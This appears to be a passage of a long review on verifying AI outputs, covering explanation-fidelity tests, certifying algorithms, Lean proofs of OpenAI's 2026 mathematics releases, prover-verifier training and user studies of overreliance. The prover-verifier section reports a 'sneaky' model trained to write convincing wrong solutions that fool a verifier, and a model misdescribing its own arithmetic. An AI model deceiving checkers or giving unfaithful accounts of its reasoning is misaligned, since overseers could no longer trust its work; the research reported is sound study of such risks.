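| Dashboard | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Agent with free use of tools | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| FAX, untested draft | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| FAX, rereading only | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| FAX | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

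FAX did more than twice as well as any baseline, though over half of the predictions from its explanations still failed. Rereading the draft made almost no difference. When the team compared the versions on identical drafts, FAX beat rereading in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The evaluator rated every method that wrote prose at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so fluency scores could not be used to tell which explanations were accurate.

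The size of FAX's advantage is less certain because the evaluator writes different tests for each explanation. FAX may report in its answer what the player did after a particular edit, and the evaluator could then use the same edit as a test. The team gave such copied tests less weight in separate experiments on tables of data, but they don't describe doing so for Crafter. They acknowledge that simple explanations may lead to easier tests, and suggest adding a set of game states that doesn't depend on the explanation. They also didn't give the other agents as many extra runs of the player, and the study had no human participants. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the untested draft.

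The experiments on tabular data show why the choice of model matters. They used classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit, and counted a prediction as correct if an edit moved the classifier's probability in the expected direction. A random explanation would score about 0.5. The language model without tools never ran the classifiers but scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70. It could guess, for example, that high glucose would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. When the team removed the most important feature from each data set and retrained the classifiers, the language model's score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while FAX stayed at about 0.7.

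### Checking a dementia report claim by claim

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested reports that language models wrote for doctors. The reports explain another model's estimate of how likely a person with mild cognitive impairment is to develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. That model uses demographic facts, cognitive tests, an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in the disease), a spinal fluid test and a genetic test. Patients often haven't had all of these tests, so a doctor may want to know whether a missing one would change the estimate.

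A program split each report into single claims. To check claims about missing tests, Kamalov used people who had taken every test, hid some of their results and later restored them. A claim that test k would change the assessment is correct if

|estimate with test k − estimate without it| ≥ 0.10.

A report might recommend a PET scan because it would change the model's assessment. That claim about the model is correct if the estimate is 0.40 without the scan and 0.55 with it. The table gives the percentage of these claims that were correct.

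| How the language model wrote the report | Three open models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 38.7 | 16.8 |
| Prose, with the missing tests named in the prompt | 26.8 | 6.3 |
| Fixed template | 40.5 | 81.5 |
| Fixed template, with false claims returned for revision | 69.4 | 99.9 |

The language models had little basis for these claims, because nothing in their input showed how the estimate would respond to a missing test. Across all four ways of writing, restoring the test moved the estimate far enough to matter for only about 26 percent of the open models' claims and 17 percent of Claude's. A report that always said the missing test wouldn't matter would have been right about 74 percent of the time for the open models' claims and 83 percent for Claude's. Only Claude's revised reports did well by that standard, but the checker had the hidden results and told the language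 model which claims were wrong. A patient who has never had the scan has no result to restore, so a developer could only try hypothetical ones.

The program ran the model again only to check claims about missing tests. It compared other claims, such as that a poor memory score raised the risk, with the model's Shapley values, but it failed to detect nearly all of these claims. In a sample of reports, it found 120 claims about the direction or ranking of factors, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. Returning false claims for revision therefore hardly improved the accuracy of such claims in the open models' reports. About 12 to 14 percent of the claims about direction were wrong with or without this step.

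Even a claim that matches the Shapley values may mislead. Between 12 and 23 percent of the total attribution went to tests whose results the model had not received, because the software substituted values for the missing results or the model responded to their absence.

### Describing a model without showing that it is right

An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately without describing how the model reached them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, but it used a different one. Its account would still predict its answers to other sums whenever it adds correctly, because both methods give the same totals. Tests on the model's internal features can distinguish the two methods. Without such tests, the best evidence that an explanation is faithful comes from predictions that a tester would not have made without it, especially predictions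 of the model's mistakes.

A high score also does not show that the output is right, because the test compares the explanation only with the model. Kamalov makes this point about the dementia reports, where a claim counts as correct if the restored test changes the model's estimate, whether or not that change is medically justified. The classifier that relies on snow to recognise wolves is a more extreme case. From the explanation "it labels any doglike animal on snow a wolf", a tester could correctly predict the labels for ten photographs of huskies on snow, even though all ten labels would be wrong.

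## Answers that come with a checkable proof

Predicting a model correctly doesn't settle whether its answers are right, but for some questions a program can settle that by giving a short proof with its answer. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 204 and 85, it can report 17 and add that 17 divides both numbers and that

5 × 85 − 2 × 204 = 17.

Since 204 is 12 × 17 and 85 is 5 × 17, 17 is a common divisor. The equation 5 × 85 − 2 × 204 = 17 shows that it is the largest, because any number that divides both 204 and 85 must also divide 17. As with the factors of 8,633, it doesn't matter how the program found the 5 and the 2.

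### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls an algorithm certifying if it supplies such a proof, known as a certificate or witness, with every output. The user, or a separate program called a checker, takes the input x, the output y and the witness w, and accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x. In the example, x is the pair 204 and 85, y is 17, and w is the pair of multipliers, −2 and 5.

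The usual way to find a greatest common divisor is Euclid's method of repeated division. Dividing 204 by 85 leaves 34, dividing 85 by 34 leaves 17, and 17 divides 34 exactly, so the answer is 17. An ordinary program prints only the 17. An extended version also records how each remainder was obtained, as 34 = 204 − 2 × 85 and 17 = 85 − 2 × 34, and combines the two equations to get 17 = 5 × 85 − 2 × 204.

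Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, came to value certificates after a mistake of their own. In 1991 their software library, LEDA, gained a program that tested whether a network of points and lines could be drawn without lines crossing. It used an algorithm that mathematicians had proved correct. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the bug, which was in the code, not the algorithm.

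Later versions of the program justify both answers. If the network can be drawn flat without crossings, the program describes such a drawing. If not, it identifies one of two patterns inside the network, such as five points that are all connected to one another. A user has to understand why these patterns can't be drawn without a crossing, but she doesn't need the harder theorem that every network with no flat drawing contains one of them, because the program has already found the pattern.

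A checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks, so it is easier to get right. If the checker rejects a witness, the user knows something went wrong but still has no answer. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, though for many problems nobody has found a suitable certificate. No certificate can prove whether a loan applicant will repay, because the outcome doesn't exist yet.

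### Verification as the test of an explanation

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply a similar idea to decisions that people make with AI advice. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. Their standard for success is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

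Verification can produce this even with a poor AI. In one of their examples, a person classifies pictures correctly 50 percent of the time and the AI only 10 percent, but its explanations show her at once whether it is right. She accepts its correct answers and classifies the other pictures herself. If she does as well on those as usual, her accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

On this theory, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and then make an argument for it. A listener can use that argument to check the answer, even if it describes their thinking inaccurately. The weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could verify a prediction by reading them.

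Two explanations can take the same form even though only one lets the reader verify the answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But if the AI labels a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may call the film terrible.

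Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Does the explanation allow verification? | Complementary performance | Ambiguous | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three ambiguous cases, people and the AI together also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. Most of the 21 failures involved feature attributions.

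The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results, and some of their judgments could have gone either way. In two experiments that used multiple-choice questions about long texts, they classified fixed explanations as not allowing verification but interactive ones as allowing it. That may be right, since follow-up questions can expose a weak answer. Still, raters who hadn't seen the results might have sorted these studies differently, and with only five successes, moving one or two would weaken the pattern considerably.

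The theory's predictions would be a fairer test of it than the table. For instance, suppose a maze has three exits and a person has to choose the one with the shortest route. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only the route to the recommended exit won't produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit will.

Three drawn routes don't prove the answer, though, because the maze could contain a shorter route that the AI missed. McConnell and colleagues describe a certificate that would rule this out. The program writes in each cell its distance from the start. The distances are right if the start has 0, neighbouring cells with no wall between them never differ by more than 1, and every cell except the start has such a neighbour whose number is exactly 1 lower. A program could check this quickly, but a person with a large maze would probably prefer the three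 routes. An explanation may therefore help someone decide even if it is weaker than a proof, so long as it is easy to use.

The theory deliberately leaves out debugging and auditing. For example, heat maps helped developers fix a network by showing that it used gender to tell doctors from nurses, though the maps didn't verify any single label. The theory also doesn't cover a loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal and needs to know what the lender actually counted against her. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation sometimes exposes a fatal flaw, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, although the doctor still has to read the scan herself.

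### Mazes with a suggested route

One of the five successes is a set of experiments by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They think people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. If checking an explanation is nearly as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

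Across five studies, 731 people recruited online worked on mazes with four exits, only one of which they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80 percent of the time, close to people's 83.5 percent accuracy in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

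In the first study, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 cells, as the researchers had predicted. They expected it to reduce overreliance at 25 × 25 but found no clear effect. At 50 × 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the exit. They also chose the right exit more often, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. Both groups had the AI's help, so the comparison doesn't by itself establish complementary performance.

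The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but participants had to trace them through the maze. In medium and large mazes, people with written directions overrelied more than people with highlights. A further exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at any maze size.

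In the third study, the highlighting turned blue wherever the route went through a wall, and overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. To change the colour, the software had to detect where the AI had broken the rules, and a program that can do this could reject the route without asking anyone. The fourth study paid participants a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. They overrelied less when the bonus was larger, which supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

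These experiments are good evidence that the effort needed to check an answer matters, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall, and in the experiments a bad route always meant a wrong exit. Participants could learn this during training, when they were told whether each answer was correct. With an ordinary AI system, the quality of the justification might not show whether the answer is right.

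A valid route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, but an invalid route doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because another route may exist. Fok and Weld note this about their version of the task, in which the AI says whether any route exists. In principle, a program could prove that there is no route by marking every cell reachable from the entrance and showing that walls enclose the marked area, with the exit outside it. For many harder problems, such as whether a large network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, nobody knows how to give a short proof whenever the answer is "no".

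### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A formal proof states a theorem and then derives it. Lean accepts the derivation only if each step follows by the rules of logic from definitions, axioms and theorems already proved. A reader who trusts the checker can skip the derivation, even if it runs to thousands of lines, but has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

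Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Take the twin prime conjecture, an unsolved problem about pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It claims that for every number n,

there is a p such that p and p + 2 are both prime, and p > n.

Suppose someone instead enters

there is a p such that if p and p + 2 are both prime, then p > n.

The second version is trivial to prove by choosing p = 4. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition after "if" is false, and in logic that makes the whole sentence true for any n. Lean would accept this as a correct proof of what the author wrote, but it wouldn't solve the twin prime problem.

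A public leaderboard on Lean's website compares AI systems on formal proofs. Reviewers carefully check new problems before they join the benchmark, while a program verifies the solutions. The organisers want problems that need little beyond the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and perhaps a page of additional setup. Reviewers therefore have much less to read than a full proof.

A Lean file may also contain gaps, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean flags the gap but lets the author continue. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems in mathematics and computer science, with a 249-page manuscript and a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry". That rules out gaps marked this way, but readers still had to check that the ten formal statements matched the original problems.

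### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release had far less formal checking. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and a typical result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

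Two days later, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 manuscripts, or 22 percent, had been verified in Lean. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. The two figures may describe much the same set of proofs, because 42 percent of the main results is about 156 if each family has one main result. The share therefore need not have nearly doubled.

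The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, including by repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

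Lean catches errors such as a wrong sign, because the faulty step would no longer follow from the ones before it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the more than half that have no Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

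Without a formal proof, a mathematician has to follow the argument herself, and some of the manuscripts make that difficult. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and acknowledges that unformalized results may contain errors.

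### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

A formal proof can also be sound without matching the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

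Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, the Lean code still supports the claim that the problem has been solved, but it doesn't support the paper's argument, which could contain a mistake even though the theorem is true. This matters because mathematicians read proofs to learn why a theorem holds and to reuse the methods. A reader who builds on a step in the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

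Outsiders cannot yet check another of OpenAI's claims. On October 26, the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists use to describe particles and forces. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Most of what language models write has no formal proof, so some researchers train them to make their ordinary written solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. They call a solution *legible* if a reader can tell whether it is correct, regardless of how the model found it.

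The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. They gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People judged solutions from the model before this training well, but became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

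In the alternative, a large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely they are to be correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role incorrect ones that do.
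3. The next round trains a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest tricks.

Let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to that problem. The prover's reward is

- V, if V is positive and the solution suits the role
- −V, if V is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if V is zero or negative.

Suppose the helpful prover writes two correct solutions, and the verifier scores them 5 and 1. The average is 3, so V, the score minus the average, is 2 for the first and −2 for the second. The reward is 2 for the first and −1 for the second, although both are correct. The reward therefore favors solutions that the small verifier model can follow.

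Over the rounds, the helpful prover became far more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those from before training. But the prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. New provers trained solely to deceive them needed more and more training to succeed. However, a neural network that has resisted a few kinds of attack might still fail against another, whereas Lean rejects any invalid step, however persuasive. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a far smaller verifier, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, people found the solutions hard to follow.

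The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed, but it points to a real risk, because the same training produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. The method also requires knowing the right answers during training, so it is unproven on questions people can't answer themselves, where they most need checkable solutions.

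Rewarding a model for a convincing solution may also make the solution a worse record of how the model reached its answer. Developers avoid grading a chain of thought they want to monitor for the same reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting the model reason in whatever way gives the most accurate answer, then having it write a separate proof for the reader to check. This might also avoid the legibility tax, but they did not test the idea.

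## What people do with evidence and explanations

A source or a proof can protect readers from a wrong answer only if they use it. Three recent experiments tested whether people do. Each gave members of the public answers from a language model, some of them wrong, and varied the accompanying material.

These studies look mainly for overreliance, which means accepting an AI output when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it as a rate, alongside the opposite error:

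overreliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs.

Overall accuracy can't replace these two rates. Suppose two of an AI's ten answers are wrong. A person who accepts all ten judges 80 percent of them correctly but catches no errors. A person who rejects both wrong answers and two right ones also judges 80 percent correctly.

The rates also do not show why someone rejected an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all of the 18 studies it reviews measure reliance, but few measure skepticism or verification directly.

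### Links under an answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers, but such explanations don't necessarily do that.

In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question. Half of its answers were wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

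| Share of answers accepted | Answer alone | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when answers came without explanations or links, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. With links but no explanations, people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

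The best design depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, participants answered 52.6 percent of the questions correctly with links alone and 51.5 percent with links and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time, and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, those figures would have been about 69 and 74 percent. The explanation would then have improved overall accuracy while still making people miss more errors.

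Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, they rejected its answer 37 percent of the time if they had opened a link and 24 percent if they had left the links unopened. Reading the pages may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to click. Participants who clicked still accepted most of the wrong answers, although all the links led to real, relevant pages. Citations in ordinary use often fail to support the answer, so they would probably help less.

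Some participants treated missing sources or explanations as a warning. In written comments, 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and 28 said they had done so when it gave no explanation. They doubted the answers without checking them, which would also lead people to reject correct answers that lack sources or explanations.

Contradictions may also have helped participants reject wrong answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it was consistent. But Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three of the 12 questions, and those questions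 may have been easier.

### The full article, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied 162 members of the public whose only task was to check an AI's work. The participants saw answers that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had told the model to produce plausible but incorrect versions. For example, it gave the location of a study in Scotland as Alberta, Canada.

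One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer's, and the last saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The explanation looks like a good bargain, since it cut the time by almost half and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But the acceptance rates show that the groups made different mistakes. Let r be the share of right answers that a group accepted and w the share of wrong ones. If exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong, then

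acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6w − 0.3. For the explanation group, acceptance minus accuracy is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about 0.6. People who read explanations therefore caught only about 40 percent of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives about 74 percent for the full-article group and 81 percent for the passages group. Irons and colleagues compared the groups directly and also found that the explanation group was significantly worse at detecting errors than either of the others.

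The explanation group made up for this by accepting about 98 percent of the right answers, compared with 91 percent in the group given the full article and 84 percent in the group given the passages. Overall accuracy was similar across the groups because right answers were more than twice as common as wrong ones. If half the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 69 percent with explanations and 82 percent with either the article or the passages.

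The instructions may have contributed to the result. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But they prompted that AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It still sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The experiment therefore shows the danger of people mistaking a one-sided argument for an independent check. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped participants catch more of them.

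The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had extracted the answers. On a seven-point scale, the explanation group rated their trust in it at 5.4, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the passage group. But the explanation group trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

Passages were a reasonable compromise between speed and care, though people who used them rejected about one right answer in six, perhaps because the three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. In an exploratory analysis, the groups were about equally accurate on simple facts such as a study's location, but people with the full article did significantly better on lists and summaries than those with an explanation.

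Irons and colleagues excluded responses on articles for which a participant had opened little or none of the supporting material, so their figures cover only responses from people who looked at it. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants did not look at the supporting material.

### Documents beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) at the University of Copenhagen showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false and a percentage for the AI's certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could reveal each of two evidence documents on the same screen with a click.

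One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false with 31 percent certainty. One group read an explanation of the verdict that quoted a document, according to which a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. Another group's explanation identified the passages that had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. A control group saw only a sentence giving the verdict and the percentage.

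Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. In pilot sessions, the researchers had asked whether each claim was true or false, but participants often focused on the documents and ignored the AI. The new question made them assess the AI's verdict.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
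| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Participants who opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Overall, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three opened none. Explanations made people less likely to open everything, but the type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often they used the AI's verdicts. The researchers planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one.

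Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the study can't measure the effect of providing them. Sun, a co-author, acknowledges that the documents may have compensated for weaknesses in the explanations, which would make the groups look more alike.

The researchers also withheld the names of the sources, so that participants' opinions of publishers wouldn't affect the results, and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Many complained that they couldn't fully trust a document without knowing its source. Some looked for clues in its format and language, and statistics made a document seem more credible to them. A real user could look at the publisher's name, which might help her reject a poor source or make her trust a famous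 one too quickly.

### Why the results differ

Opening the evidence took much less effort in the Copenhagen study than in Kim and colleagues' study, where participants had to follow a link to another website and find the relevant passage. Only 45 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants (15 percent) opened a link every time they could, whereas 64 percent of the Copenhagen participants opened both documents every time. This fits the maze experiments, in which people relied less on wrong advice when it was easy to check.

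Convenience can't be the whole explanation, though. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, participants thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher opened ordinary links in 64 percent of the cases where ChatGPT provided them. The main experiment asked people to answer questions, while the other two asked them to judge an AI's output, so checking was their task. Warren and colleagues suggest that fact-checking may also have seemed more important than answering trivia. But they note that in an earlier experiment on health questions, people clicked only about 7 percent of the links.

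The tasks also affect what counts as overreliance. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could reject one of Theta's answers only by choosing the opposite answer. Copenhagen participants could ask for more research without deciding whether the claim was true, which made it easier not to follow a wrong verdict. So the lower rate of overreliance in Copenhagen (36 percent, compared with at least 68 percent for Theta) is not evidence that documents work better than links.

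The explanations also differed. In the CSIRO study, the explanation argued for an answer, and readers had no article to compare it with. Irons and colleagues relate their result to earlier research on automation, which found that people often benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become less likely to notice its errors when it also recommends a decision. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 percent.

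The verdict explanations in Copenhagen recommended a verdict too, but they quoted documents that the reader could open beside them. People who read these explanations used wrong verdicts only 4 points more often than the control group, which could easily be chance. The three studies suggest that a recommendation does most harm when the reader can't easily compare it with the evidence. This would fit Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only when they allow verification. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to keep the task the same and vary both the explanation and the access to evidence, with one group given neither.

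### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the problem starts when a system makes a recommendation. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what you should do, even when unsure, and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster and should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls *evaluative AI*.

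Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. An explanation then gives them reasons to accept that option, but if they are not convinced, the system offers little help with the alternatives. Without a recommendation, people have nothing to follow blindly or reject out of distrust. Miller also cites research by Gary Klein and colleagues on how experts decide. Experts use intuition to find a few likely options, and good decision makers then look for evidence for and against each one.

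When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But the description makes Prudence easy to prefer, and people don't always like what helps them. In an experiment Miller discusses, Buçinca and colleagues tested measures such as having people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These measures slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked them least.

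*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) shows what such a system might look like. Given a photograph of a skin lesion, it lists features that count for and against each possible diagnosis. It scores them with a *weight of evidence*, usually defined as

W = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ],

where e is a feature and h is a diagnosis. Suppose an irregular border is four times as likely if the lesion is a melanoma as if it is not. Its weight is log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of melanoma. If an even colour is only half as likely with melanoma, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.7. The ratio inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio that researchers later used to redefine MYCIN's certainty factors.

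Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach by showing participants evidence for and against the possible answers. These participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who got a recommendation. They also did better than people who saw only an explanation. But they were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to go against the AI when it was right (underreliance). These results are encouraging, though they come from a team that includes the proposal's author.

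The Copenhagen experiment gives some indirect evidence from 2026. Readers of the uncertainty explanations, which mentioned passages on both sides, used 32 percent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39 percent for readers of the verdict explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants also found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing. The experiment did not fully test Miller's idea, because everyone still saw a verdict. Irons and colleagues mention other fact-checking experiments in which people saw a case for and against a claim, and they think this format may reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

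Removing the recommendation doesn't remove the model's mistakes. If the skin program wrongly detects an irregular border, it will present false evidence for melanoma, and a user who can't judge borders has no way to notice. Where an AI is much more accurate than its users, hiding its recommendation could also make their decisions worse. Miller limits the proposal to important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to consider the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach for fields such as medicine and law, but acknowledges that it takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

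### What is known about experts

All three experiments recruited ordinary people online, and experts might behave differently. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators, who care more about a data set's quality, may be less inclined to accept an explanation. Experts can also check an answer against what they already know. For example, an ecologist who knows where a threatened bird lives could reject a wrong location before opening the article.

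Studies of trained people so far don't show that expertise solves the problem. In the clinical vignette trial, explanations were not shown to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model's advice. In a study Miller describes, many expert board-game players did not seriously consider an AI assistant's recommendations or explanations. The explanations changed some players' behaviour, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

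Warnings may not be enough to make people check an AI's answers carefully. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, not specifically of experts, telling people where a particular AI tended to fail worked better. This gave them a reason to check some answers more carefully than others.

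If Miller is right about how experts think, evaluative AI should help experts more than it helps beginners, who may never consider the right option. But a busy doctor might read only the evidence that favours her first guess. To find out, researchers would need to give professionals real decisions from their own field, include some misleading evidence, and record which evidence they open as well as what they decide.
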